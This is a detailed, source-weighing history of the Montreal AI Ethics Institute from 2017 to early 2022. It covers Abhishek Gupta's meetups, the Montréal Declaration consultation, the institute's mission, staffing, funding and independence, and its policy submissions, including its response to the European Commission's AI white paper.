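# The Montreal AI Ethics Institute: Its Founding and Early History under Abhishek Gupta

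## Who founded the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, and how did it begin?

The Montreal AI Ethics Institute (MAIEI) is a Canadian non-profit that promotes AI ethics literacy, the knowledge the public needs to understand and take part in decisions about artificial intelligence (AI). AI ethics is the study of right and wrong in building and using AI, including questions of bias, privacy and accountability. The institute grew out of free discussion evenings that Abhishek Gupta (1992–2024), a software engineer, began in Montreal in July 2017. Gupta and Renjie Butalid, who worked at McGill University's centre for entrepreneurship, launched it as an organisation in May 2018.

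The group spent much of its first year on a public consultation about the draft Montreal Declaration, a set of ethical principles for AI developed in an effort led by the Université de Montréal. A public consultation is an invitation from a government or other body to comment on a draft policy, and the term also covers meetings where people prepare such comments. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Public Consultations* page lists written responses to several public bodies, and many of these responses drew on such meetings.

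### Montreal in 2017

In the spring of 2017, about 150 AI researchers worked at McGill and the Université de Montréal. That made the city one of the world's largest centres of basic research in deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, according to McGill University's *How Montreal aims to become a world centre of artificial intelligence* (2017). In 2016, a federal research fund had granted a combined $213 million to projects at Montreal universities related to AI and machine learning, according to McGill News' *Rise of the machines*.

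Companies came to Montreal for its researchers. Facebook opened a laboratory there on 15 September 2017 under Joëlle Pineau, an AI specialist at McGill, with Prime Minister Justin Trudeau at the launch (*Facebook opens AI lab in Canada, with Trudeau on hand*, 2017). Three weeks later, Hassabis (2017) announced a Montreal office for DeepMind, the AI company he runs, in *Strengthening our commitment to Canadian research*.

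On 3 November 2017, the Université de Montréal opened its draft declaration for comment. The draft was based on seven values and proposed a principle for each. The university's *About the Montréal Declaration on Responsible AI* lists the values as well-being, autonomy, justice, privacy, knowledge, democracy and responsibility. On 9 November, Travers (2017) reported that the principle for responsibility was that AI developers should work against the risks of their own innovations.

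### The founders and their reasons

Gupta was born in India, earned a computer science degree from McGill in 2015 and then worked as a software engineer at Ericsson, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *In Memoriam* (2024). Akif (2019) wrote in *Exploring the ethical implications of AI*, a profile for McGill's magazine, that Gupta's curiosity about AI began with an introductory course Pineau taught. By 2017 he was building a startup that used deep learning to predict the outcomes of mental health treatment.

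Butalid's background was in business. According to the World Economic Forum's *Renjie Butalid* profile, he was associate director of McGill's Dobson Centre for Entrepreneurship, which runs an annual startup competition, and raised more than $8 million while leading the centre's expansion.

Gupta told Akif that an invitation to the United Nations' AI for Good Global Summit in Geneva changed his direction. The discussions there persuaded him that one startup could make only a small difference, while a larger problem was growing around the ethics of AI. He also worried that the most important debates were happening in private. Public events on AI tended to be lectures, where ordinary citizens could only listen. Where people took an interest in AI ethics, he found "mostly talk and very little action".

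The profile may not be a fully independent account. A Mo Akif also appears among the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's former staff, as director of communications, so the author was probably close to the organisation at some point.

The summit story also needs a small correction, because Gupta seems to have had the idea before he arrived in Geneva. In the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Open Letter* (2024), Butalid recalled that he and Gupta first met in early 2017, when Gupta wanted advice on funding an AI ethics community in Montreal. The summit took place that June. In his own list of talks, Gupta described himself as organiser of the Montreal delegation and gave his subject as the AI ethics work under way in the city. His speaker biography for the FWD50 conference also credits him with forming and leading the delegation. Butalid was writing seven years later and may have misdated the conversation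 by a few months, but the summit looks more likely to have prompted the meetings, which began within about a month of it, than to have given Gupta the idea.

### How a meetup ran

Gupta advertised the AI Ethics Meetup, as the evenings came to be known, on Meetup, a website for organising local events. He announced the group's second session for Wednesday 19 July. That date fell on a Wednesday in 2017, and the group met every two weeks, so the first session was probably on or about 5 July. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Call for AI Ethics Fellows to Better Understand the Societal Impacts* (2018), a press release from that December, also gives July 2017 as the start. (Elsewhere in the same release Gupta has been organising the community "for the past two years", which is generous.)

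The second session took place in the morning at the Université de Montréal and covered how to embed values in machines. Yoshua Bengio, the university's best-known AI researcher, had ten minutes to talk about a grant from the Open Philanthropy foundation. Participants were then to split into small groups for forty minutes and work out "concrete, feasible proposals", which a spokesperson from each group would present to everyone. Gupta stressed in the announcement that the group was open to anyone interested, not only deep learning specialists.

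The later sessions kept this order but moved to the evening, from 6:30 to 8:00. Gupta posted readings in advance and often made them compulsory. For an evening on algorithmic discrimination at work, Meetup's *AI Ethics* notice divided the readings into "Beginner" and "Veteran". After a five-minute introduction, people split into small groups, then came back together to compare conclusions. The discussion continued between meetings on the messaging service Slack.

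Group work varied with the aim of the session. In one series, members tried to write their own ethics framework. Each group drafted a version, and then everyone argued over the points still in dispute. The idea, according to the Meetup notice, was that starting with more viewpoints would produce a stronger framework. An evening with readings on political persuasion ran more like a debate. Its Meetup notice said that groups would have twenty minutes to themselves, and then each would present for three minutes and take questions from the others for four.

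It is harder to say whether this opened the debate to ordinary citizens. A Canadian Press story from December 2017, published by CFJC Today as *Montreal seeks to be world leader in responsible artificial intelligence research*, described fortnightly meetings where "computer scientists, researchers, lawyers and other techies" discussed whether a computer should give medical advice and whether courts should use algorithms in parole decisions. Gupta listed the story on his website as coverage of his work, and wrote there that members came from computer science, law, sociology, business and policy. Akif described a wider crowd, with an older high school teacher debating self-driving cars with doctoral students. The meetings were free and open to anyone, but the compulsory reading may have put some people off, and the press description suggests that many of those who came were professionals.

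### The sessions on the Montreal Declaration

The university's draft gave the group a text to work on and someone to send the results to. According to Meetup's *AI Ethics* notice, the third session on the draft was to cover two of its seven values, knowledge and democracy. Members had to read those sections and prepare some thoughts beforehand, which they could also share on Slack.

The plan set aside five minutes at 6:30 to explain the goals. People would then choose between two groups, one for each value, and discuss it for fifty minutes. From 7:25 the groups would present summaries and take comments from everyone else, and the last five minutes were for closing remarks and feedback. Meetup's *AI Ethics* notice for the "FINAL" working session, at the Montreal Neurological Institute, has the same timetable but lists responsibility as the only value.

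The group held one more meeting to combine the results. According to the Meetup notice, members would spend eighty minutes going through the complete document while someone recorded their comments. The group intended to send a single submission to the consultation. If members wanted significant changes, it would also publish those in a separate document setting out the group's opinions.

The sources disagree on how many meetings Gupta held. Marc-Antoine Dilhac, the Université de Montréal philosopher who led the Declaration, told Akif that Gupta organised seven "in no time", to review each of the seven principles. The notice for the last meeting refers to "the previous 4 sessions", which makes five in all. The way the principles were divided also fits five meetings. The third session covered two and the final working session covered one, which leaves four for the first two sessions, or two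 each if they followed the pattern of the third. Dilhac was speaking more than a year later and could easily have misremembered seven principles as seven meetings. However, the notices record what Gupta planned, and he may have held other meetings that he advertised elsewhere. Five is the better supported number, but the evidence is not enough to reconcile the two accounts with confidence.

The group's effect on the final text is also uncertain. The university ran its own, larger consultation, with 15 workshops over three months and more than 500 participants, and the number of principles rose from seven to ten. The additions included solidarity, inclusion, caution and environmental sustainability. The Université de Montréal credits the changes to the deliberation as a whole, and its lists of the Declaration's scientific team and consulted experts do not include Gupta, who called himself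 an "early contributor". Dilhac, however, said that Gupta and his team prepared a substantial report on the draft and had "no doubt contributed to its success". His comments are good evidence that the organisers noticed and valued the group's work, but they do not connect it to any particular change.

*Official Launch of the Montréal Declaration for Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence*, from Mila, the Quebec AI research institute, marked the completion of the text in December 2018. MAIEI appears in the Declaration's list of signatory organisations, *Les organismes et entreprises signataires de la Déclaration*, where Gupta signed as "Founder". The institute has counted the Declaration among its policy contributions ever since. Much of that contribution probably came before the institute existed, because five fortnightly sessions starting in November 2017 would have ended early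 in 2018.

### From meetup to institute

Gupta asked Butalid about funding in early 2017, and Butalid advised him to build a startup organisation around the community and expect the resources to follow. More than a year passed before they acted on this advice. Meanwhile, Gupta ran the meetups, held a series of workshops at McGill and spoke at a growing number of conferences.

According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's open letter, Butalid registered a web domain for the institute in May 2018, and the two men outlined what the organisation would be. The institute also dates its launch to that month, and had already done so in a December 2018 press release. NewCities' *Abhishek Gupta* (2018), a biography dated 7 May, is consistent with this, since it describes him as founder of the "Montreal AI Ethics community" and doesn't mention an institute. Neither Butalid's letter nor the obituary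 mentions legal incorporation, so "launch" here seems to mean a name, a website and a plan.

The meetups continued under the new name. One Meetup notice advertised an evening on inclusive cities that MAIEI held with the Montreal branch of Global Shapers, a World Economic Forum network for young people. Like the earlier sessions, it had compulsory readings, and the hosts hoped to turn the discussion into a short article.

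According to Butalid, the institute was first mentioned publicly within a month of the domain registration, in *Artificial Intelligence as a Force for Good*, an article Gupta wrote with Gideon Rosenblatt for Stanford Social Innovation Review. The institute's *Press* page dates it to June 2018. The article describes how charities and social enterprises could use AI to raise money and run their programmes, and opens with a crisis line that analysed some 65 million text messages to find the words most associated with a high risk of suicide. The four obstacles it discusses are funding, technical complexity, data and computing power. It barely discusses bias or accountability, which is odd for an ethics institute's first public mention. MAIEI does not appear in the main text, so the mention was presumably in an author note. Gupta had been more cautious about AI that February, when he and Fenwick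 McKelvey of Concordia University warned in a World Economic Forum article against "treating AI as inherently good".

That February article also appears on the institute's press page, along with a Globe and Mail story from December 2017, both published before the institute existed. MAIEI has tended to treat the meetups and the organisation as continuous, which explains why its beginning is sometimes dated to 2017 and sometimes to 2018.

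### One founder or two

The same continuity explains why sources differ on who founded the institute. Gupta wrote on his website that he had founded both the institute and the meetup group, and did not mention Butalid. In its December 2018 press release, the institute called Gupta "founder" and Butalid "co-founder", and it later used the same titles on its staff page. Its *About* page lists both men as founders, then pays tribute to Gupta alone under the heading "Honoring Our Founder".

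These titles make sense if "founder" refers to the community and "co-founder" to the organisation. Gupta started the meetups, and people in Montreal knew him for them; he won the city's Community Organizer of the Year award in 2018. Butalid helped turn the group into an institute. He was called co-founder in print within the institute's first year, and McGill University's *Montreal puts stake in ground for ethical AI* (2019) used the title the following April. Butalid gave Gupta the larger share of the credit. In a speech printed as the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Honouring Abhishek Gupta at the Montreal Startup Community Awards 2024* (2024), he said that Gupta had taken MAIEI "from zero to one".

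In his open letter, Butalid called Gupta the "heart and public face" of the institute and said that he himself looked after operations, fundraising and partnerships. He wrote this after Gupta's death, but earlier documents are consistent with it. Gupta's list of talks for May 2018 alone shows him at a business conference in Montreal, leading Canada's delegation at the next AI for Good summit in Geneva, and on a panel at RightsCon, a digital rights conference in Toronto. The December press release lists Butalid as the contact for enquiries. In April 2019 Butalid was still at the Dobson Centre and Gupta was by then an engineer at Microsoft, so both founders were running the institute alongside other jobs.

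## What was its mission, and how was it staffed and funded?

Over its first three years, MAIEI's stated mission changed from defining humanity's place in a world of algorithms to "democratizing AI ethics literacy". Most of the people who worked there seem to have also had another job or a place at a university. Its money came from donations, paid newsletter subscriptions and corporate sponsorship, but the institute's funding pages list no amounts.

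### How the mission changed

In the Montréal Declaration's list of signatory organisations, the institute gave an early version of its mission as "defining humanity's place in a world increasingly characterized and driven by algorithms". The entry is undated but is probably from December 2018 or later, because the organisers only finished the Declaration that month. According to the entry, MAIEI would also build public understanding of AI's effects on society and help "diverse stakeholders" take part in shaping technical and policy measures.

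Butalid admitted in 2019 that the first version of the mission was a little grandiose, but the institute was still using it in June 2020. In a response to the European Commission's white paper on AI that month, the institute introduced itself as a research institute "helping humanity define its place" in such a world (Montreal AI Ethics Institute, 2020).

By October 2020, several descriptions of the institute's mission were in use. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The State of AI Ethics* (2020), the second edition of its collection of research and news summaries, described the institute as helping people understand the effects of AI on society and act on them. Gupta's biography at the back of the report kept the phrase about humanity's place. In *State of AI Ethics October 2020 Report*, an announcement to a mailing list for internet researchers, Gupta (2020) wrote instead that the institute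 focused on applied technical and policy research.

*The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* (2021), from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute (MAIEI), uses the phrase "democratizing AI ethics literacy". Its opening page also changes MAIEI's description from "research institute" to "non-profit organization", which suits the new emphasis on teaching. But *Making Responsible AI the Norm rather than the Exception* (2021), which the institute submitted to a US government commission on 13 January, has the older mission on its cover. The submission drew on a workshop from the previous September, so the cover may have come from an old template.

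The older mission lasted longest in the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Our Open Access Policy*, which was last updated in June 2024 and still has the line about humanity's place. The overlaps suggest that MAIEI revised its documents one at a time and didn't adopt a new mission on a particular day.

### The argument behind it

The different wordings rest on the same argument. Governments and companies make decisions about AI that affect everyone. People outside those institutions can influence the decisions only if they understand enough to take part, so good AI policy depends on a public that knows something about AI. On its *About* page, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute expresses this as a belief that "civic competence is the foundation of change". Gupta used the same term in the title of a TEDx talk, *Civic Competence Against the Invisible Hand of AI*. In his note to the institute's *The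 State of AI Ethics Report Volume 4* (2021), he described the talk as a call for people inside and outside the industry to question the technology around them.

The submission to the US commission illustrates how this was meant to work. The commission had published recommendations on how government agencies should develop and use AI. MAIEI's staff analysed them, held a workshop for anyone in its community who wanted to comment, and combined the results. According to MAIEI, participants repeatedly asked how the government would choose which agencies would go first. They also worried that the public would not see the documentation and audits of these systems. MAIEI included both points in the submission as recommendations.

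It is less clear that the institute's publications reached the citizens the argument is about. MAIEI described its June 2020 report as a resource for researchers and practitioners who made decisions for their organisations. It intended the October edition for a wider group, "from machine learning experts to human rights activists and policymakers", but most of these people still have a professional interest in the subject. The institute's *Living Dictionary*, which explains technical terms in plain language to readers with no background, fits the mission better. Professionals may pass on what they learn, and better informed officials may write better policy, but that is a different route from the one the mission describes.

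### Who did the work

Volunteers probably did much of the work of the Montreal AI Ethics Institute (MAIEI). Most contributors to its October 2020 report are listed with another employer or a university. Gupta, for example, was at Microsoft, and researcher Victoria Heath was also a communications manager at Creative Commons, according to the institute's website that month. Having another job doesn't prove that a contributor was unpaid, but it suggests that few people lived on what the institute paid them.

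There is also evidence that MAIEI paid people. In January 2021 Gupta thanked two corporate sponsors whose support allowed "fair compensation" for those who contributed to the report and ran the institute's activities. The April 2021 report ended with an appeal for donations to help "pay for our staff and tech stack". The institute's donation page contains the same words but has no date, so it is poor evidence for any later year.

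Butalid's open letter of December 2024 suggests the opposite. In it, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute set itself the goal of becoming "a fully functioning institute with paid staff, researchers, and funded projects". He would hardly have called this a goal if the institute already had them. The simplest explanation that fits these documents is that MAIEI paid some people for some of their work around 2021, perhaps as fees or part-time wages, and had little or no regular paid staff by the end of 2024. The documents do not show who was paid, how much, or whether the founders took a salary, and only the contributors could say how many hours they worked and on what terms.

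More is known about roles. The core team of ten in the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's April 2021 report had the job titles of a much larger organisation:

- Gupta and Butalid were directors, and Gupta was also principal researcher.
- Marianna Ganapini was faculty director, Victoria Heath was associate director for governance and strategy, and Mo Akif was director of communications.
- Four managers looked after partnerships, business development, network engagement and the educational programme.
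- Shannon Egan was a research intern.

At least seven of the ten team members, including the intern and three of the four managers, wrote research summaries for that edition, though their titles give the impression that the team mostly did management work.

The core team also shrank, from 15 people in October 2020 to 12 in January 2021 and ten in April. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 5)* (July 2021) lists a team of about five, as does its *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022). Meanwhile, the number of outside contributors the institute thanked rose from four in January 2021 to 19 in February 2022.

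Some of the core team's shrinkage was a change of label. Four members of the April team, including Heath and Egan, were listed among the outside contributors by July, and two people from the January team had made the same move by April. The line between staff and contributors was evidently loose, so the smaller core team does not mean that fewer people were helping. The team may have shrunk because there was less money to pay staff, or because people finished degrees or changed jobs.

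The Org's *Montreal AI Ethics Institute*, a profile on a website of organisation charts, lists 11 to 50 employees without citing a source. That range fits the teams of late 2020 and January 2021 if everyone on them counts as an employee, but it is too high for 2022.

### Legal form

The Montreal AI Ethics Institute (MAIEI) calls itself a "registered Canadian non-profit organization" in *Our Contributions Policy*, last updated on 15 December 2020. The policy also mentions a corporate charter, co-directors and legal counsel, which suggests that the institute had incorporated by then. The policy does not give a registration number or the law under which the institute registered.

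In Canada, a non-profit organisation is not necessarily a charity. Registered charities can issue tax receipts for donations and must file annual returns, parts of which the government publishes. Neither the contributions policy nor the donation page mentions charitable status or tax receipts, though a charity asking for money would usually mention them.

Web searches do not turn up a federal corporate entry for MAIEI. This is weak evidence, because search engines may not cover the official registers well and MAIEI could have registered in Quebec. An entry in either register would help establish when the institute incorporated and who its directors have been.

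### Where the money came from

The clearest record of corporate funding is in the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's January 2021 report. The report's sponsors were BCG Gamma, the data science arm of Boston Consulting Group, and Borealis AI, the Royal Bank of Canada's AI research centre. The report does not give the amounts. The April edition has no sponsors' page at the front, and at the end the institute invited organisations to contact it about supporting later editions.

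On its *About* page, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute (MAIEI) describes a business model based on "sponsored content and donations". It reasons that a website funded by advertising has to attract clicks and collect data about its readers. Without advertising, MAIEI could publish "unsexy content like summaries of research papers" and pay for software that did not track people.

Readers can also pay for *The AI Ethics Brief*, the institute's email newsletter. It had more than 15,000 subscribers by December 2024, but the open letter does not include the number who paid. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *State of AI Ethics Report Volume 7* (2025) thanks paid subscribers for keeping the newsletter free for everyone. The institute promises never to put anything behind a paywall, so a paid subscription is in effect a regular donation.

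This promise is part of a broader commitment to open access. MAIEI's open access policy places its original work under a Creative Commons Attribution licence. Anyone may copy, translate or adapt it for any purpose if they credit the author, link to the source and the licence, and explain any changes. The policy's example is a Spanish translation of an interview. The institute wanted to reach more people this way, and free material suits a mission of public education. It also gave up the option of charging for its reports, which left it more dependent on donors and sponsors.

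Under MAIEI's contributions policy, funders have no control over the institute's mission, programmes, events or publications. The institute does not take money to lobby for particular laws, and it never supports candidates for office. It prefers gifts without conditions, but it will accept money for a specific project if the conditions are reasonable. If the project ends early, the money goes to a similar one.

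The policy is weakest on transparency. The institute will "generally" name donors of $10,000 or more on its website, but they can ask to remain anonymous, and MAIEI will then keep their identity confidential unless the law requires disclosure. It makes no commitment to name smaller donors. A company may therefore have funded the institute even if the website does not name it.

### Was it independent of the industry?

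Gupta was a machine learning engineer at Microsoft when MAIEI published its first six State of AI Ethics reports, and he sat on a responsible AI board there. He later moved to BCG. His job at Microsoft created a potential conflict of interest, because he was working for a large AI company while advising governments on AI in the name of an institute that spoke for the public. Even without pressure from his employer, he might have preferred recommendations that companies like Microsoft would accept.

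Gupta was open about his job at Microsoft. He signed the responses to the European Commission and the US commission with both his titles, and his biography in the reports mentions the company.

The reports are some help in judging whether it mattered, because Gupta wrote the short article summaries in them. In the April 2021 edition he summarised two articles by Microsoft, one about users' trust in AI and the other about designing objects that computer vision can recognise more easily. He also summarised a Quartz article about the danger of letting corporations lead AI research and a Markup article about Facebook breaking a promise to Congress. The January edition opened with an essay by three outside researchers that condemned Google for firing Timnit Gebru, a leader of its ethical AI team. MAIEI was clearly willing to publish criticism of large technology companies, but Google and Facebook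 were not Gupta's employers, so these examples are weaker evidence of how freely he could write about Microsoft.

The sponsors of the January 2021 report also contributed to its content. Steven Mills, BCG's chief AI ethics officer, wrote the foreword. Another BCG employee introduced the chapter on the future of AI ethics, and the interim head of Borealis AI introduced the one on discrimination. Academics, independent researchers and MAIEI's own staff introduced other chapters, so the sponsors did not dominate. Still, BCG advises clients on responsible AI, and writing the foreword was good publicity for that work. The contributions policy, last revised a month earlier, bars funders from deciding on content but not from contributing it. It also does not define "sponsored content".

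Gupta later took a job at BCG, which makes this sponsorship look more awkward. But he was still at Microsoft in February 2022, more than a year after the sponsored report, and the order of events alone is no reason to think the job and the sponsorship were connected.

MAIEI also belonged to groups in which technology companies take part. Its website lists the Partnership on AI, the LF AI & Data Foundation, the AI Alliance and a US government consortium on AI safety as partners. Belonging to the same group as a company is different from taking its money, and an institute that wants to influence how companies build AI has good reason to meet them.

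However, the formal safeguards cover only contributions to the institute, and Gupta's salary came from his employer without passing through MAIEI's accounts. The contributions policy has no rule about outside jobs, and it leaves approval of funding agreements to the institute's lawyers and its co-directors, one of whom was Gupta.

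## How did it grow between 2018 and early 2022?

MAIEI was mainly a Montreal discussion group for its first two years. In the spring of 2020 it became an online publisher, producing a newsletter, a series of long reports and written advice to public bodies in Canada, Europe and the United States. Its output in these years is easy to count, but there is much less evidence that it changed anyone's decisions.

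### The local phase, 2018–19

In December 2018, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute said that it and its community had more than 1,350 members. Three months later, Akif wrote that the meetups had attracted more than 1,400 participants since 2017. Neither the institute nor Akif explained the count. If the second figure is the total attendance at about 45 fortnightly sessions, the average was just over 30 people, which is plausible for an evening of small-group discussion. But the two figures are so close that both may be counts of the group's members on Meetup, who can join without ever attending.

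Gupta and Carl Mörch, a psychologist at the Université du Québec à Montréal, developed an open-access framework for applying responsible AI principles to mental health applications. Gupta told Akif that he had shared ideas from the meetups with Canadian officials at a G7 conference on AI in December 2018.

The institute had some connection with Dawson College, a public college in Montreal. Its press page, which collects coverage of the institute and its people, lists a June 2019 announcement of a major investment in an AI project at the college. The announcement presumably mentions the institute or someone from it, but it is unclear from the headline whether the institute advised on the project, taught at the college or did something else.

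### The fellowship that became an internship

On 21 December 2018, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute invited applications from around the world for a one-year fellowship. Fellows would stay in their own cities and meet for a week in Montreal in June 2019, then for two days in November 2019 and again in April 2020. Butalid said the fellowship would focus on applied experiments, ideally run by and for the communities that AI would affect. Applications closed on 3 March 2019.

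BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, reported the call for applications that December. The headline listed on the institute's press page covers only the launch. In March 2019, Akif wrote that the first ten researchers would begin that summer.

The fellowship probably did not run as planned. In July 2019, a month after the fellows were due in Montreal, the institute introduced a different group in *Meet the inaugural cohort of the MAIEI Summer Research Internship!* (2019). These were 16 remote, part-time interns chosen from more than 130 applicants. The announcement does not mention the fellowship. When Gupta described the institute's work to an interviewer the following year, he mentioned the internship but not the fellowship. No list of fellows seems to have appeared.

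The most likely explanation is that the internship replaced the fellowship. The institute may not have found enough money to bring ten people together three times in a year. In December it had promised to announce partners, mentors and advisers "shortly", but no such announcement has turned up either.

The internship brought in people from well outside Montreal. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute (MAIEI) listed interns from six countries, including Cameroon and Uganda, and only one of the 16 biographies clearly places the intern in Montreal. MAIEI was therefore working remotely with people abroad before the pandemic. Six of the interns joined a project called "State of AI Ethics", the name the institute gave its first report a year later. One of the six, Tania De Gasperis, co-wrote that report.

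### The move online

The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's list of consultations includes six public workshops between early May and early July 2020. Covid-19 had stopped most public meetings in Montreal that March, and Quebec restricted indoor gatherings for much of the period, so the institute almost certainly held the workshops online.

People abroad could join the online meetings, and Europeans had reason to, since two of the workshops were about European Union policy and one was about Scottish policy. It is unclear how many Europeans attended, because the institute thanked its community for contributing without giving numbers or locations.

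The team also grew. In *The Ethics of AI in Medtech* (Abitbol, 2020), an interview by the head of a medical technology company, Gupta said that six people worked at the institute. The interview was published on 28 June but probably took place in March, because Gupta mentioned sending a response to the federal government "last week" and the institute dated that response 22 March. By October the core team had more than twelve members.

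### One consultation from start to finish

The institute's response to the European Commission shows how it turned discussion into policy advice. The Commission, which proposes EU laws, published its *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* on 19 February 2020. The paper set out options for regulating the technology. According to the paper, the Commission invited comments through an online survey until 14 June.

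MAIEI's staff analysed the white paper and discussed it with the public at workshops on 27 May and 3 June. Gupta and Camylle Lanteigne, a researcher at the institute, then wrote the response, *Report prepared by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute* (Gupta and Lanteigne, 2020). They went through the survey's 15 questions in order, scoring each proposal from one to five or choosing an answer, and then explaining why. The survey's comment boxes allowed only 500 characters, so they repeatedly referred the Commission to an attached PDF.

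Gupta and Lanteigne seem to have worked close to the deadline. Some references in their *Response to the European Commission's white paper on AI (2020)* have an access date of 14 June, the last day of the consultation. The institute posted the document on its website three days later, with a list of 15 recommendations.

The workshops clearly influenced only one answer, about the use of facial recognition and similar technology in public places. Participants had talked mostly about contact tracing apps, which record who has been near an infected person. They doubted that governments and large technology companies would delete the data after the pandemic, and they rejected the idea that people had to choose between privacy and public health. One participant suggested asking for a good reason not to regulate facial recognition, so that its defenders would have to justify leaving it unregulated.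 Gupta and Lanteigne adopted that argument.

They attributed none of their other answers to participants. The discussions may have influenced those answers too, but the response reads mainly as the work of its two authors, with help from the public on one difficult question.

### Did the Commission follow the advice?

In April 2021 the European Commission proposed the Artificial Intelligence Act. The Commission staff's *Impact Assessment* (2021) explains the choices behind it, so readers can compare the proposal with what MAIEI had asked for.

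The white paper had raised the idea of limiting new compulsory requirements to high-risk uses of AI. Gupta and Lanteigne wanted similar requirements for every system. Their example of a seemingly harmless system was software that labels the photographs on a phone. Google's version once labelled a picture of a Black man and woman as "gorillas". They also warned that developers could combine simple, loosely regulated systems into more complex ones with unpredictable effects.

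The European Commission studied this approach as one of its main options and decided against it. The proposed law placed most of its requirements on high-risk systems, with voluntary codes of conduct for the rest and a few transparency rules for systems like chatbots. The Commission reasoned that covering everything would also increase trust in many applications where more trust would make little difference.

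Many other respondents to the consultation wanted broader rules, as MAIEI did. According to *Commission*, a note on the interim results in the European law journal eucrim, 30.6% of respondents were sceptical about restricting the law to high-risk AI, while 42.5% supported the restriction. The European Commission would therefore have had reason to consider broader rules even without MAIEI's response.

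The institute was inconsistent on whether to ban facial recognition. Its recommendations called for a ban, but in the survey Gupta and Lanteigne chose the answer that biometric identification in public spaces should wait until the EU had specific rules, rather than the answer that it should never be allowed. The Commission rejected a complete ban on remote biometric identification in public spaces. It proposed to prohibit certain uses and limit others, which is closer to the survey answer than to the recommendation.

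Gupta and Lanteigne also wanted people to have a "right to negotiate" decisions made by AI. A company would have to give its reasons, and the person could then dispute the factors it had used or supply new information. The idea came from MAIEI's earlier response to Canada's privacy commissioner. The nearest match to this right is "effective redress", a broader idea that the European Commission listed among the requirements it had considered and discarded.

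MAIEI wanted AI systems checked both before and after they went on sale, and the Commission chose the same approach to enforcement. But the survey had listed that combination as an answer option, so the Commission already had it in mind.

More than 1,250 stakeholders commented on the white paper, and many raised the same issues. The comparison shows no proposal that must have come from MAIEI, and the Commission turned down three of the institute's more demanding ideas. The response may still have added some weight to arguments that others were making, but the effect of one submission among so many is very hard to detect.

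### Other advice to public bodies

The institute prepared several other responses in these years, usually in the same way. All but the last in this table come from its list of consultations, which leaves out the submission to the US commission.

| Recipient or partner | Subject | Known dates |
|---|---|---|
| Australian Human Rights Commission and World Economic Forum | Responsible innovation in AI | Before mid-2020 |
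| Privacy Commissioner of Canada | Changes to federal privacy law to deal with AI | Response: 22 March 2020 |
| Scottish Government | Scotland's AI strategy | Workshop: 4 May 2020 |
| Partnership on AI | When and how to publish AI research that people could misuse | Two workshops: May 2020 |
| World Intellectual Property Organization | Rights in works made by or with AI | Workshop: 5 July 2020 |
| Electronic Frontier Foundation | Transparency in how online platforms moderate content | Not given |
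| US National Security Commission on AI | How government agencies should develop and use AI | Workshop: September 2020; response: 13 January 2021 |

The Canadian response was the most substantial. Mirka Snyder Caron, a senior associate at the institute, wrote the 78-page document with Gupta, according to the institute. The institute says the privacy commissioner's office had also invited it to a closed roundtable. If so, that is better evidence of its standing than a reply to a public survey, which anyone can send.

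MAIEI also criticised COVI, a contact tracing app that Mila, Montreal's leading AI research centre, proposed in 2020 to help fight Covid-19 in Canada. The institute questioned how far the designers had considered diversity, and what they assumed about how people would use the app and how useful it would be. It also found gaps in what Mila had disclosed about transparency, accountability and security. The critique is a sign that the institute was willing to disagree publicly with a powerful local organisation.

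### The newsletter and the first six reports

The AI Ethics Brief, a newsletter that was weekly at first, probably began in early 2020. Its eighth issue, which would have come out about seven weeks after the first, refers to "the post-ClearviewAI world". Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, only became widely known in January 2020. By mid-June the institute had printed the newsletter's address on the cover of its response to the European Commission.

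That issue gave short accounts of research papers, with links to fuller summaries on the institute's website. One paper used facial recognition to examine the politics of attacks on machine learning systems. The institute added a note directing readers who were new to machine learning security to its online learning community. This was close to the institute's stated mission, because it helped people follow research they might not have read on their own.

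The State of AI Ethics reports collected the same kind of material in a longer form. The first, *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* (Gupta, Lanteigne and colleagues, 2020), lists nine authors on its cover, including Butalid and Akif. Four more followed at intervals of three or four months, in October 2020 and in January, April and July 2021, and a sixth came out in February 2022.

For each volume, team members and outside contributors summarised research papers, while Gupta summarised news articles. The editors grouped the summaries into chapters by subject, such as discrimination or the future of AI ethics. Readers could use a volume as a guide to several months of work in the field, though its coverage depended on what the team had chosen to read. The summaries were mostly of other people's research, so the reports are better evidence of the institute's teaching than of original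 research.

The reports' format changed most in January 2021, when sponsors and invited specialists introduced the volume and its chapters. The number of outside contributors also rose over the following year, and the reports became less a product of the institute's staff and more like an edited collection.

### Evidence of influence

Gupta's biographies describe his meetup group as the largest of its kind in the world. The membership figures from 2018 and 2019 suggest that it was large for one city, but there seem to be no figures for similar groups elsewhere to compare them with. The claim also depends on what "its kind" means. In his interview with Abitbol, Gupta called the community "one of the only public consultation firms for this subject". If "its kind" means such firms, the group may have been the largest because there were few others.

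Opinions from outside the institute are scarce. Dilhac, who led the Montreal Declaration, was the most enthusiastic. "Some talk, others act," he told Akif, and he put Gupta in the second group. He had seen Gupta organise meetings and deliver a report, so he could speak to Gupta's energy. His praise does not address the doubt raised in 2019 by the anthropologist Gabriella Coleman, then at McGill, about whether responsible AI initiatives in general would achieve their goals.

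Press attention increased. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's press page has nine entries for 2018 and 16 for 2021. The outlets were mostly Canadian and specialist at first, but later included the BBC, Vice and Scientific American. However, the institute compiled the list itself and counted generously. Some entries are articles by its own people, and two from 2021 are about a former intern leaving a job at the Pentagon.

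That intern was Alka Patel, whom the US Department of Defense chose in early 2020 to lead its work on AI ethics principles. Gupta presented her appointment to Abitbol as a success for the internship. The internship may have helped, but it was a part-time summer project and is unlikely to have been the main reason the Pentagon hired her. Patel was already a lawyer with degrees in engineering and business, and she had spent several years working on rules for the responsible use of technology.

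By early 2022, Gupta's reputation had reached government. In January he spoke about AI ethics at the Communications Security Establishment, Canada's electronic intelligence agency, according to his own list of talks. In February, the institute added to its press page US Senator Ron Wyden's announcement of the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill to make companies more open about automated decisions. The institute presumably supported the bill, which did not become law.

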